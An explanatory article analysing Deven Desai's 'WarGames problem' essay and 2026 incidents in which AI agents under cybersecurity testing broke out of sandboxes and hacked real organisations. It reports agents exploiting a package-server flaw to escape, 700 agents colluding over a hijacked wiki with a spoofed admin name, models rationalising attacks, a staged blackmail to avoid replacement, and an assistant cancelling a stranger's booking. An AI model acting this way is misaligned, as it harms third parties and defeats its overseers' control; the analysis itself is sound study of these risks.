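# The "WarGames problem" essay and whether AI companies control their agents

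## The 2026 agent incidents and the terms needed to discuss them

The "WarGames problem" is a name for what happens when software tries every route to its goal because nobody has specified which routes are off limits. Deven Desai, a professor of business law and ethics at the Georgia Institute of Technology, uses the name in *The 'WarGames' problem* (2026), an essay that The Conversation published in late September and the science site Mapping Ignorance republished on 6 October. The name comes from the 1983 film *WarGames*, in which an AI plays a game that threatens to start a real nuclear war. Desai was responding to months of news about AI systems breaking into other organisations' computers. He argues that the systems had not "gone rogue", as much of the coverage said, and that the phrase wrongly suggests their makers could have done little. Those makers are chiefly OpenAI, which runs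 ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and Google, which makes Gemini. Whether these companies control what they build depends partly on what happened in the incidents and partly on what "control" means.

### From language model to agent

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can act on other computer systems over many steps without a person approving each one. A language model on its own only produces text. A developer turns it into an agent by adding access to tools, such as web search, and a set of instructions, according to *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* (Tuquero, 2026). Ordinary software reads the model's output, carries out any action it requests, and returns the result to the model as new text. The model then responds with another request, and this loop can run for a very long time.

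An agent's tools determine what it can do. OpenAI gave its research agents something close to a working computer, with a command line, the programming language Python, a browser and a way to install software, according to OpenAI's technical report on its July incident. Consumer assistants have fewer tools but can still do damage. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) recounts how an Australian man asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out fitness class, without telling it how. The assistant found a flaw in the booking system and used it to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. When he asked to move up a waitlist, again without saying how, the assistant found that any user could cancel another's reservation, and it removed a stranger from the list.

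### Sandboxes, evaluations and safeguards

Nearly all the incidents that made the news began in tests. AI companies usually run such tests in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to be separate from outside systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's sandboxes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud that carry out the actions a model requests, but restrict what code the model can run and whether its actions affect the outside world.

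Sandboxes vary in how isolated they are. OpenAI ran some tasks with no internet access and others with limited browsing. It also let models install software packages through Artifactory, an internally hosted package service with its own internet connection. A sandbox can fail because an agent breaks through a barrier or because the people running the test left the barrier down, and the 2026 incidents include both kinds of failure.

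A cybersecurity evaluation measures how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. Many are "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the testers hide a secret string, the flag, that an agent can retrieve only by breaking into a program. ExploitGym, the evaluation behind the most serious incident of the summer, contains 898 tasks built from real vulnerabilities in popular software, including the Linux kernel. In each task, the agent is given a reported vulnerability and must produce a working attack (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). When academic researchers published the test in May 2026, the two best models were Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which succeeded on 157 tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which succeeded on 120. The testers ask the agent to attack the software in the test, so an incident occurs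 when it attacks software that belongs to somebody else.

Safeguards block harmful actions. They include refusals that developers train into the model, classifiers (separate programs that screen inputs and outputs), and monitors that check for problems. Testers often reduce them for cybersecurity evaluations. In its first statement on the July incident, OpenAI (2026) said that it left out the classifiers used in its public products, and used models with reduced refusals, in order to "estimate maximal cyber capabilities". A model that refuses a hacking task scores nothing even if it could have completed it, so a test with every safeguard running would mostly measure the safeguards. OpenAI also needs to know the model's full capabilities to decide how strong the released product's safeguards should be. Anthropic gave a similar reason for testing at all. In a statement quoted in PBS News' *Anthropic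 says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, it said that companies test a model before release "precisely because we don't yet know what it is capable of".

The reasoning is sound, but it makes safety depend much more on the sandbox. With refusals lowered and classifiers off, the sandbox is the main barrier between a capable hacking agent and other people's computers. Anthropic, assessing its own incidents in September, wrote that the safeguards on its released products would have added a layer of defence that the tests lacked. The test incidents are therefore weaker evidence about the products people use than about the underlying models. The gym booking is slight evidence that the problem extends to products, since it happened to an ordinary user.

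### A timeline of the incidents

- 8–13 July: OpenAI agents taking ExploitGym got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.
- 16 July: Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without yet knowing whose model was behind it.
- 21 July: OpenAI announced that the agents were its own.
- July: In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, as the institute set out in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026).
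- 30 July: Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had accessed the systems of three organisations during evaluations, as reported in Xinhua's *Anthropic discloses real-world cyber evaluation incidents involving AI models* (2026).
- August: A Meta model had also broken into another company during a test, CNN reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026).
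- 9 September: Anthropic reported a fourth incident.
- 18 September: The New York Times reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies in cybersecurity experiments, a case that Desai's essay lists.
- 25 September: The Australian government said that an OpenAI agent had got into a health-statistics portal, and The New York Times reported that OpenAI agents had meddled with US government websites; Siew (2026), in *As rogue AI agents target governments, humans at the wheel struggle*, covers both.
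- 26 September: Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents.

Most of these dates are when somebody told the public about an incident, which could be well after it happened. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, six days after the main intrusion into Hugging Face had ended. Anthropic found its first three cases by searching more than 141,000 past evaluation runs, which it began doing only after OpenAI's disclosure. Xinhua adds that two of the three organisations had not known of the access until Anthropic wrote to them. In the Australian case, according to Siew, OpenAI found the breach in August and emailed a government agency's general inbox on 10 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the company had taken "too long". OpenAI disputed that the American cases were security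 breaches, though it said its technology had behaved in "unexpected and concerning ways". The list of known incidents grows as companies search their records more thoroughly, so a company's absence from it is weak evidence that its agents stayed inside their limits.

### What the Axios report counted

The figure of tens of thousands needs more care than the rest of the list. *Scoop*, the Axios report (Mills, 2026), attributes it to unnamed sources. The sources define an incident as an occasion when one of the companies' frontier models (their most capable ones) took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as escaping a sandbox, hijacking a website, getting around guardrails or trying to avoid a monitor. Failed attempts count too. Some incidents come from work similar to red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave so that they can correct it. Most are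 not known to have caused real-world harm.

Mills reports that the companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more, so even a small percentage of bad runs produces a large total. According to Anthropic's safety report on its model Claude Opus 5.5, the model tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs of an adversarial test whose tasks it could not solve from inside. At that rate, a million runs would yield 15,000 attempts. Anthropic's July review found three cases of access to real organisations in some 141,000 runs, or about one in 47,000. Those three cases were real intrusions, while the 1.5% figure counts attempts under conditions designed to provoke them, but a headline about "security incidents" can refer to either.

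The report still matters, because the sources also told Mills that the incidents ranged in severity and were comparable to what OpenAI had been disclosing that week, that some had happened outside testing, and that the total could grow well beyond the figure given. But the figure cannot be used as a count of break-ins, and people on different sides of the argument have repeated it without its definition. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of the AI industry, called it an "incident toll" the same day in *AI agent incident toll has risen to tens of thousands* (Marcus, 2026). He did mention the statement that most incidents caused no known harm, and reasonably asked about the others, for which the Axios report gives no number. Desai cites the same figure as incidents "involving their agents".

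### How the press described the events

Desai's main example is a New York Times article of 24 August on the Hugging Face intrusion, which described "A.I. bots going rogue and independently spearheading a cyberattack." Desai calls this representative of much news coverage, and similar examples are easy to find. The summary of PBS News' *Hacks by autonomous AI agents raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026) describes models that "went rogue and hacked into other organizations". Axios put "rogue" in quotation marks in August, but not in the October headline of Sabin (2026), *Rogue AI agents expose internet's frail foundation*. Other reporting did not use the word. The PBS headline on Anthropic's July disclosure said only that the company's models had hacked three organisations during testing.

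"Rogue" has at least two meanings in these stories. For some readers it implies a program with a will of its own that has turned against its makers. Others use it only for action that nobody authorised. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, used the second meaning when he told Tuquero that agents may "go rogue" when they take actions that their original instructions did not explicitly outline. Taken literally, that definition is too broad, because people use agents to choose steps that nobody spelled out. Marcus, interviewed in PBS News' *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*, thought that people lack everyday words for these events that avoid treating software as a person.

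"Escaped" raises a separate problem because it implies that a model broke through a barrier. *Anthropic Reveals Claude Escaped Testing, Breaching Three Companies* (Muncaster, 2026) uses the word for Anthropic's July cases. But Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular, had left internet access on through a misunderstanding while telling the models they had none, so there was no barrier to break through. The word does fit OpenAI's agents, which reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory.

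### Two senses of "control"

A dog owner decides whether the dog goes out, which park it goes to and whether it runs off the lead, and can take it home at any moment. But the owner cannot guarantee that the dog will leave a stranger's picnic alone once it is off the lead. The owner could therefore truthfully answer either yes or no when asked whether they control the dog.

Companies are in a similar position with their agents. Control can mean the power to stop, which a company has if it decides whether, where and with what access an agent runs, and can shut it down. It can also mean the ability to prevent, which a company has only if it can reliably keep a running agent from doing what it was not meant to do. The power to stop can partly make up for a missing ability to prevent, as when an owner keeps a dog on the lead, but this restricts what the dog or the agent can do. Using that power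 also depends on knowledge. OpenAI could have shut down its evaluation at any point between 8 and 19 July, but the people who would have given the order did not know what the agents were doing.

Both senses of control appear in the Axios report of 26 September. OpenAI told Mills that it was pausing training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards, which is an exercise of the power to stop. AI executives and safety researchers in the same report express limited confidence that companies will be able to prevent all problematic behaviour by their models, which is compatible with OpenAI's statement. Desai objects that talk of rogue agents makes them seem "beyond the control" of the companies that built them. This objection is much easier to defend in the first sense of control than in the second.

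## Desai's argument that software without limits does not go rogue

Desai is a law professor who works closely with computer scientists. According to the author's note in Desai and Riedl (2026), an article in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal, Desai has a law degree from Yale, holds a named chair at Georgia Tech and is affiliated with Yale's Information Society Project. Desai is also associate director for law, policy and ethics at Georgia Tech's Machine Learning Center. Mark Riedl, the article's other author, is a computer scientist at Georgia Tech.

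The essay on the 2026 incidents is much shorter, at about 1,300 words, and has had two subtitles. The Conversation published Desai's *The 'War Games' problem* with the subtitle "Computer science has long understood what it takes to keep AI under control", and the Conway Daily Sun, a New Hampshire newspaper, carried it on 29 September. When Mapping Ignorance republished it a week later, the subtitle was "AI agents don't go rogue", which is also Desai's first sentence. The first subtitle is a claim about engineering and the second is about a word. A reader could think "rogue" is a silly word for software and also think that nobody yet knows how to make a capable agent stay within its instructions.

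### The argument in five steps

Put in order, the argument runs as follows:

1. Only humans go rogue, so AI agents do not. This is a definition.
2. An AI agent pursues a fixed objective: it takes its goal as given, whatever the goal leaves out. This is an empirical claim about how agents work.
3. If nobody specifies the limits of what software may do, it will pursue every possible option to reach its goal. This is an empirical prediction.
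4. Computer scientists have recognised this behaviour for decades. This is a historical claim.
5. The companies could therefore have done something about the incidents, and talk of rogue agents hides that. This is a judgement of responsibility, though it depends on the empirical claim that effective measures existed.

Desai links to a paper on SSRN, a repository of research preprints, for the point about limits. Desai cites the standard AI textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig for the point about fixed objectives.

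The claim that only humans go rogue is about what "going rogue" means, so no incident report could refute it. The claim makes sense if going rogue requires a will of one's own. But Desai has also used the phrase more loosely, for software. Desai and Riedl's *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) has a section headed "APIs Mediate an AI Agent's Ability to Go Rogue". (An API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests that one program accepts from another.) The essay's opening line therefore makes most sense as advice to journalists about a misleading word. Desai acknowledges that the agents broke into other people's systems and lists the cases.

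The prediction in step 3 is too strong if Desai means it literally. In the adversarial test behind Anthropic's 1.5% figure, Claude Opus 5.5 did not try to leave its sandbox in the other 98.5% of runs, although getting out was an option. A defender of Desai could reply that Anthropic had trained the model not to do such things, so limits of a kind were present. That is fair, but it makes the prediction hard to test, since any good behaviour can then be credited to some limit and any bad behaviour to a missing one. A safer claim is that an agent will sometimes take a harmful route that nobody ruled out, which is enough to cause trouble across so many test runs.

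The assistant that cancelled a stranger's gym reservation fits this weaker version well, but the case also raises the question of who should have specified the limit. Desai writes that "you" should not be surprised if "you" leave the limits out. In the gym case, "you" might be the customer who gave the instruction, the company that supplied the assistant, or the gym, whose software let any user cancel anyone's place. Desai is criticizing the AI companies, which are the obvious target when they run the test themselves. When a customer is using the product, step 5 does not follow from step 3 alone.

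The word "limits" is also ambiguous, because it can mean rules or technical barriers. Desai writes about what software is "allowed to do", while the summary published with the essay is about controlling "what it can and can't do". A company can tell an agent not to touch outside systems, which the agent might disregard, or it can cut the connection, which the agent might find a way around.

Mike Masnick of Techdirt agrees with Desai that the agents did not really go rogue. He says they did "literally what they were asked to do", which was to accomplish a goal by any means necessary. But a tester who doesn't specify a method has not asked agents to do whatever it takes, just as someone who asks a friend to get concert tickets has not asked the friend to steal them. OpenAI had also set at least one limit, since its agents had to exploit a flaw to get out of their sandbox, as Masnick acknowledges.

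The idea in step 4 is old, so no AI company can say in 2026 that nobody warned it. The film critic Ebert (1983), in *WarGames movie review & film summary*, told readers of a Chicago newspaper that "Computers only do what they are programmed to do", even when the result is illogical. His example was the word processor he was using to write the review. It rejected a line width of 90 characters as too wide and then rejected 100 as too narrow, because it read only the first two digits, 10.

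But people can warn of a problem before anyone knows how to solve it, as doctors recognised tuberculosis long before they could cure it. In the body of the essay, Desai says that computer science has "recognized" the problem, while the original subtitle says that it has understood "what it takes" to keep AI under control. Step 5 depends on a claim closer to the subtitle's, because companies are to blame for leaving out a measure only if it was available.

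Ebert's maxim also fits his word processor better than it fits a language model. A programmer wrote the faulty code that read two digits, and another programmer could find the line and fix it. Nobody at OpenAI wrote code to make an agent attack Hugging Face. The agent's behaviour came from training on enormous amounts of text and practice tasks, and from the goal and tools the testers gave it. This doesn't excuse OpenAI, which did the training and chose the goal and tools, but "they programmed it that way" is a less complete explanation than it was in 1983.

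In step 5, Desai complains about the word "rogue". Fortune (2026) made a similar complaint in August, calling such language "convenient for the technology companies" because it draws attention away from human responsibility. The complaint also covered "escape", and "hallucinate" as a word for getting an answer wrong.

Readers are probably not so easily misled. Banks have had human traders who went rogue by anybody's definition, and people still asked why the bank had let one employee run up such losses. The public reaction to the AI incidents was similar. The Australian prime minister complained about OpenAI, and PBS News put "going rogue" in a headline about calls for regulation. The word "rogue" may still do some harm, particularly if it leads people to look for a motive in the software instead of at the test set-up. But it did not stop politicians or journalists from blaming the companies.

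### The film and how well it fits

In *WarGames*, the US Air Force runs surprise drills to test whether missile crews will launch when ordered. According to Inverse, 22% of staff fail. John McKittrick, an official at the air-defence command NORAD, recommends turning command and control over to a computer, the War Operation Plan Response or WOPR, which simulates nuclear wars and calculates the best response. Meanwhile David Lightman, a Seattle teenager looking for a games company's computer, dials phone numbers until he reaches a machine that offers a menu of games. The machine is WOPR. When he picks Global Thermonuclear War, its simulated attack appears on the screens of the real early-warning system.

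NORAD prepares to retaliate, then learns that the bases it believed destroyed are unharmed. WOPR continues the game. It needs the launch codes to fire the missiles itself, so it starts searching for them by brute force. The staff cannot log in to cancel the launch, and they decide against disconnecting the computer because the missiles would then launch automatically. Lightman and the computer's designer, Stephen Falken, set it to play noughts and crosses against itself. After a long run of draws, it works through every nuclear-war scenario, finds that nobody wins any of them, and proposes a game of chess.

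Much of the film suits Desai's argument. In *Which games not to play*, published a month before Desai's essay, Crick (2026) points out that the film's computer has an objective and "pursues it with impressive fidelity", without anger or hunger for power, but lacks the judgement to see when the objective has become the problem. Crick places the decisive mistake at the beginning, when an officer hesitates to turn his key and his superiors treat the hesitation as a defect to engineer away, though it might have contained useful judgement. NORAD's staff later find that they can't intervene because of a decision that people at NORAD made, and Desai's essay assigns responsibility in the same way.

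The film fits less well on the question of limits. WOPR does not have the launch codes, which exist to stop anyone without them from launching. The people who built the system had therefore set a limit, and the computer breaks it. As far as the film shows, nobody had told WOPR not to guess the codes, so there was a barrier but no explicit rule. The film is therefore a fairly good parallel for OpenAI's agents, which also got through a barrier, but a poor illustration of software that had no limits.

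The film is also a poor comparison for a company's power to stop its AI. At the climax, the people who run WOPR can neither give it orders nor switch it off. Desai objects when newspapers give the impression that OpenAI and Anthropic are in the same position. The objection is right, because OpenAI could have ended its evaluation without setting off anything worse. OpenAI just didn't know that it needed to, whereas the officers in the film can watch the launch codes fall into place but can't stop WOPR. Crick observes that today's computing is so spread out that there is "no single WOPR left to unplug". This is true of the internet in general, but a company testing its own model on its own account can shut it down almost that simply.

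The film's ending, in which WOPR stops because it learns that its goal is unattainable, has no counterpart in 2026. An agent taking a hacking test usually has an attainable goal, and when it can't reach that goal by legitimate means, it can turn to illegitimate ones instead of stopping, as Claude Opus 5.5 did when it tried to leave its sandbox.

WOPR also has just a game with rules and a way of scoring wars, while a 2026 agent receives its goal in ordinary language and runs on a model trained on a vast amount of human writing, including much about why people should not break into others' computers. The model may therefore have learned a limit that a tester forgets to mention, which WOPR had not. A good human assistant would not need to be told to leave strangers' gym bookings alone. If an agent cancels one, the cause might be a missing instruction or training that failed to give the agent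 ordinary good sense, and Desai's account fits only the first well.

Anthropic's July cases are probably the incidents closest to *WarGames*. In the film, Lightman starts what he thinks is a game without checking what the computer is connected to, which turns out to be real warning systems. Anthropic and its testing partner likewise assumed without checking that their exercise was sealed off, but it was not.

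The film changed policy, but officials in Washington drew a different lesson from it than Desai does. Crick, relying on the historian Fred Kaplan, recounts that President Reagan watched it at Camp David and asked advisers whether somebody could really break into the government's most sensitive computers. General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reported back that the problem was considerably worse than Reagan thought. The episode contributed to a directive on the security of telecommunications and automated information systems, which Reagan signed in September 1984. The White House was worried about outsiders breaking in, as the teenager with the modem does in the film. Desai's concern, that software given a goal might escape, is also in the film but had less influence at the time.

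### Which limits Desai has in mind

Desai and Riedl set out a remedy at greater length in a law journal article responding to scholars who want regulation before AI agents cause havoc. They use agency law, the law on people who act for others, to identify what could go wrong, and computer science to find solutions. In their view, client-server architectures, in which one program makes requests and another decides whether to carry them out, already address several of the concerns. They call this "arguably stronger than" the ways law disciplines a human agent. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* summarises their position as a preference for computer science over new rules modelled on human agents.

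If existing engineering already deals with much of the problem, then in the summer of 2026 either the companies had good tools and did not use them, or the tools were weaker than Desai and Riedl thought. Desai's essay favours the first explanation. The Hugging Face case gives some support to each. OpenAI had run other tasks with no internet access at all, so it could have used a stricter arrangement but did not. However, the agents reached the internet by finding a flaw in Artifactory, a package server that was itself supposed to handle only certain requests.

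In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl also have a section on limiting agents through value alignment, which means training a model so that its behaviour fits human values. Unlike control over servers, this limit has to work inside the model, and OpenAI deliberately weakened it for its test by using models with reduced refusals. A company that relies on training to limit an agent needs the ability to prevent unwanted behaviour, and whether any company has that ability is much more contested than whether it can disconnect a cable.

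Marcus has proposed more ordinary measures. He told PBS News that the industry needs standards that evolve over time, as finance has, with companies in violation if they ignore them. He suggested monitoring what agents are doing, making sure that sandboxes work, and using the best sandboxes available. None of this requires a breakthrough, which supports Desai's claim that something could have been done. Unlike Desai and Riedl, Marcus wants somebody to make companies take these measures. His view of how quickly companies adopt good practice on their own seems more realistic, given that Anthropic searched its records over the summer only after OpenAI had gone public.

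Any remedy that depends on stating limits works only if somebody thinks of the limit first. Crick mentions an argument by Heidy Khlaaf, a specialist in the safety of engineered systems, that a system can do exactly what its designers specified and still be hazardous, because the specification itself can be wrong. Writing a complete list of prohibitions in advance is much harder than saying afterward that OpenAI should have forbidden its agents to attack the package service. A broad barrier, such as having no network connection, is therefore worth more than a long list of prohibitions.

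### The companies' own choices

Desai's argument is strongest where it relies least on claims about the nature of software. Even if agents can go rogue in some sense, their goals are not really fixed, and nobody knows how to make them reliably obey, people at OpenAI still chose to run a hacking test. They lowered the safeguards, gave the agents a route to a service with its own internet connection, and let the test continue for days. They could have decided differently each time, and the agents could not have reached Hugging Face without that route.

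In *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, Newport puts this more harshly than Desai. He calls it "spectacularly negligent" to equip an agent with powerful hacking tools and let it run for days with no attempt to monitor it. He may be overstating the lack of monitoring, since OpenAI eventually detected suspicious activity, though too late to protect anybody.

OpenAI's need to measure a model's full capabilities justifies the lowered refusals but not the network connection. If anything, it makes the connection harder to defend, because the company knew the sandbox had to contain the model.

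OpenAI can also say that the flaw in Artifactory was previously unknown, so it could not have repaired it. But it could have expected that there might be such a flaw. Earlier models had already completed more than a hundred of ExploitGym's attacks on real software. A company that gives this kind of test to a stronger model should allow for the possibility that the model will also be able to attack the software that contains it.

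Newport extends the criticism to the decision to build this kind of agent at all. He argues that companies could use other ways of making plans, and cites Tesla's self-driving technology, the protein-structure program AlphaFold and Cicero, which plays the board game Diplomacy. This argument is less persuasive, since each of those systems does one kind of thing, while companies want language-model agents because a customer can ask them for almost anything. His proposal would require companies to give up most of what the agents are for, which is a much larger demand than asking them to disconnect a test from the internet.

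The argument from the companies' choices depends only on their having had the power to stop, which nobody disputes. It is therefore compatible with the view that they cannot reliably prevent a running agent from misbehaving. If that view is correct, the case against OpenAI is stronger, because a company that knows it can't count on an agent to behave has more reason to be careful about what the agent can reach.

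## Other grounds for rejecting the word "rogue"

Desai was one of several writers who rejected the word "rogue" in the autumn of 2026. Most of the others based their objections on something other than missing limits. They also drew different lessons from the same events, ranging from telling agents not to hack to slowing AI development.

### Too limited to go rogue

Ken Archer, a philosopher who works on responsible AI at Microsoft, and Nobel Suhendra, who studies computer science at Oxford, think the incidents expose a weakness in AI's intelligence. Their essay in the magazine Noema, *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (2026), discusses the Hugging Face attack and an earlier staged test in which an Anthropic model blackmailed an employee to avoid being replaced.

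Archer and Suhendra begin with chess engines, which can beat any human without ever registering that a game is pointless. Nobody fears a chess engine, because its goal never changes and every situation it meets is a legal position on a board. An AI system with wider uses has to cope with situations its builders did not foresee. Archer and Suhendra think that real competence in such situations includes noticing when events have made an instruction absurd, and going back to clarify it. They call the rogue AI of science fiction a contradiction because it can do everything except this.

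In their view, today's language models cannot do it either. They call the models "plot extenders" because a model continues a story that its input has started and cannot recognize when the story itself is incoherent. An agent whose input describes a hacking contest therefore keeps producing whatever comes next in a hacking contest. Giving it tools, a body or the ability to learn from results would not by itself change this. They conclude that what looks like rebellion is "the boundaries of AI's generality".

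Desai blames people for leaving out limits. If Archer and Suhendra are right, the agent also cannot supply the limits that people forget.

The contradiction is less convincing than the description of language models. It applies to an all-powerful general intelligence, but an agent could break into a company with far less ability. An agent could also understand a command without caring about its purpose. Students who cheat know what exams are for, and an intelligent system might likewise see that its plan was absurd from its user's point of view and carry on.

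An agent that could not question its plan would be safer in one respect, because it would never decide that it knew better than its owner. But it would keep going until somebody stopped it. Archer and Suhendra acknowledge in their subtitle that such agents "still pose risks."

In their University of Michigan working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, updated July 2026), the computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton argue that safety requires some independent judgement. They draw a comparison with children, who from the age of three or four begin to resist adult requests that they see as harmful or unfair. This helps to keep them safe when no responsible adult is around. Chai and Railton acknowledge that independence also brings risks, since an agent that makes its own plans may plan to avoid being switched off. A company would like an agent that refuses to hack strangers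 but never refuses to stop, and training it to refuse to hack might also encourage it to refuse to stop.

### Models that questioned their task

Some of Anthropic's test cases count against the claim that language models cannot question a plot. In one, an internal research model that could not reach its fictional target scanned roughly 9,000 others and broke into a company's application. It later worked out that it was in a cloud account "with no connection to the capture-the-flag challenge" and ended its attack, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The testers had told the model it was in a simulation, so it stopped by rejecting part of their story.

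Archer and Suhendra could reply that stopping was just the next step in another familiar plot, in which a careful tester finds a stranger's computer and backs away. But a model that extends that plot does what a thoughtful person would have done, and if every possible behaviour counts as extending a plot, no evidence could refute the theory. A better reply would be that the model questioned only whether its target belonged to the exercise, not whether the exercise made sense. This is narrower than the questioning they have in mind, though it would have been enough to spare Hugging Face.

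Other models noticed the problem but did not stop. Forkast reported that Claude Opus 4.7 ran one evaluation four times and each time identified the target as a real company in its written reasoning. According to the security company Sophos, Claude Mythos 5 worked out at one point that it had reached the real internet, but then found reasons to keep treating everything as simulated. Security Affairs' *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* describes a model that assumed it had permission to attack a real company because it could reach the company's system from the test network.

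Anthropic calls this "motivated reasoning". *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists it as one of two alignment problems behind the incidents, the other being a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task. Motivated reasoning resembles a common human failing more than a missing capacity, since people with a profitable plan also find reasons to dismiss their doubts about it.

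These cases are too few to show that newer models are better at stopping. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* includes a statement from Anthropic warning that the incidents were isolated and not a controlled comparison. But one model that questions its situation and stops is enough to show that "cannot" is too strong.

### Rejecting the word while staying alarmed

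In *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, published on the technology site Techdirt in September 2026, Glyn Moody calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that is great for clickbait. The article still expresses alarm, and the rest of its headline is about researchers who want AI development to slow down.

Moody describes how OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board for solving tasks together. In May they began making edits under what looked like an administrator's name, but with a Cyrillic letter in place of the Latin "e" it resembles. Moody also reports findings about the Hugging Face attack from Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to communicate, and 700 of them worked together on the attack. They exchanged over 70,000 messages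 and files on one message board in less than a week. Cotra had expected to find only a few escaped agents leaving each other notes. The agents had also worked out a general method for recovering the answer to any task in ExploitGym, whereas Cotra had assumed they were only trying to steal the answers to their own tasks.

All of this is just as worrying even if the agents had no will of their own. Whether or not they are called "rogue", a company that plans for only one misbehaving agent is poorly prepared for 700 that cooperate.

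People inside the industry were issuing warnings at the same time. Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September, saying that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then gave a personal estimate of a more than 10% chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade. Days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for cooperation between companies and countries to "pace" the most advanced AI. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, recounts these warnings in order to disagree with them, and is more worried about people who use AI to hurt other people.

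The writer Cory Doctorow also denies that AI went rogue, but he dismisses the extinction warnings. *LLMs are real, AI is fake* (Doctorow, 2026) attributes them to a corporate culture in which AI companies' staff frighten themselves. Moody and Doctorow both reject the word "rogue", so rejecting it evidently doesn't commit anyone to a particular view of how dangerous the agents are.

The author and consultant Leon Furze argues that the lack of a rogue AI is "exactly why it should worry you". One case in his *Rogue AI* (2026) is an attack that the security firm Dream uncovered on a government in the Asia-Pacific region. Over four days, up to eight agents working in parallel compromised 85 government accounts and gained access to more than 2,500 personnel records. The attackers had built the system from two open-source frameworks that anyone can download. If the agents were doing what their operators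 wanted, making them more obedient would not have protected anyone.

Before the 2026 incidents, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2025) had already called for a similar shift of attention. *AI going rogue?* urges researchers to focus less on the worst conceivable outcomes and more on how societies use AI. The government attack is a good reason to take that advice, but the advice hardly addresses agents that do things their operators do not want, such as those on the German wiki. A society has to deal with both problems.

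### Whether the word excuses the companies

The journalist Eoin Higgins thinks that the word "rogue" lets companies "off the hook". His best example in *There are no "rogue" AI agents* (2026) is OpenAI's September announcement that "AI agents in our research environment" had sent data to outside services "when they shouldn't have". OpenAI had found 53 cases that involved images people had uploaded. The agents are the subject of OpenAI's sentence, and the company appears only as the owner of the environment.

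Higgins's claim that the agents' actions were "unexpected—but not restricted" is less well supported. He points out that OpenAI's agents had been doing fairly mundane data collection and turned to hacking when they struggled to get the data. He then cites a post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, mentioned a review of the agents' internet access, and infers from the wording that there were no guardrails. Altman's sentence doesn't show whether there were any. Only the records of each incident can show whether restrictions existed, and in the Hugging Face case the agents had certainly got past one barrier.

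According to Higgins, OpenAI had an easy solution, which was to disallow hacking and tell its agents to stay out of private servers. He suspects that the company left out these instructions because it wanted to see what the agents would do, but an oversight would explain the omission just as well. But Ramy Rahman, an engineer at the security company ArmorCode whom Higgins interviewed, calls it "extremely difficult" to give AI the right amount of privilege and guide it through a task.

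SE Gyges, who writes a newsletter on AI, proposes supervision instead. In *AI Isn't That Dangerous*, Gyges (2026) says that so-called rogue AIs are ones that somebody forgot to turn off or wasn't watching, and that people should watch AIs as they watch banks and power plants. This fits the Hugging Face case better than Higgins's proposal, because the agents there ran for days before anyone at OpenAI understood what was happening. But supervision is more work than it sounds when the agents exchange tens of thousands of messages in a week.

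### Whether acting requires intentions

Some of the objections are philosophical. Higgins says that AI cannot "take independent actions", and if that is true, an agent cannot go rogue. Furze quotes similar objections from the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who was answering an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel had described OpenAI's agents as "giddy with excitement" and written of AI "civilizations" that rose and fell inside the company. Seth replied that the agents do not experience anything, think things, want things or figure things out.

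Seth's first objection is much easier to defend than the second. Chai and Railton agree that there is little reason to think existing agents have conscious experiences. But OpenAI's agents found a flaw in Artifactory that nobody had known about, and it is hard to describe this without a phrase like "figure out". Furze admits using such language too.

On a common philosophical view, an action, such as closing a window, differs from a mere event, such as sneezing, because somebody intended it. Some philosophers also require a living body, or goals that the agent sets for itself. A language-model agent may not act at all by these standards.

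Chai and Railton treat agency as a matter of degree instead. They list seven capacities:

- representing the environment and the available behaviours
- having goals
- estimating what each behaviour is worth
- choosing between behaviours
- planning and monitoring a sequence of actions
- learning when results differ from expectations
- doing all this without outside control

A sponge larva has some of these capacities, since it swims towards light, avoids threats and finds a place on a reef to settle. So does a robotic vacuum cleaner that maps a room and checks the floor for dust. Neither is much of an agent, but their movements make sense only in terms of a task, unlike those of a grain of sand drifting in a current. AI agents have these capacities to a much higher degree.

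People still set most of an AI agent's final goals, as Chai and Railton note, while the agent works out the steps. Critics of the word "rogue" tend to stress that people set the goals, but the trouble usually comes from the steps the agent chooses. A courier told where to deliver a parcel may likewise decide to drive along the pavement to get there on time. In OpenAI's test, the testers chose ExploitGym, but involving Hugging Face was the agents' idea.

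Chai and Railton also point to corporations, which pursue goals, own property and pay fines without having a unified mind. This comparison shows that acting does not require a single mind, but it leaves open whether acting requires any mind at all. A corporation's actions depend largely on the intentions of the people inside it, and an AI agent has no such people.

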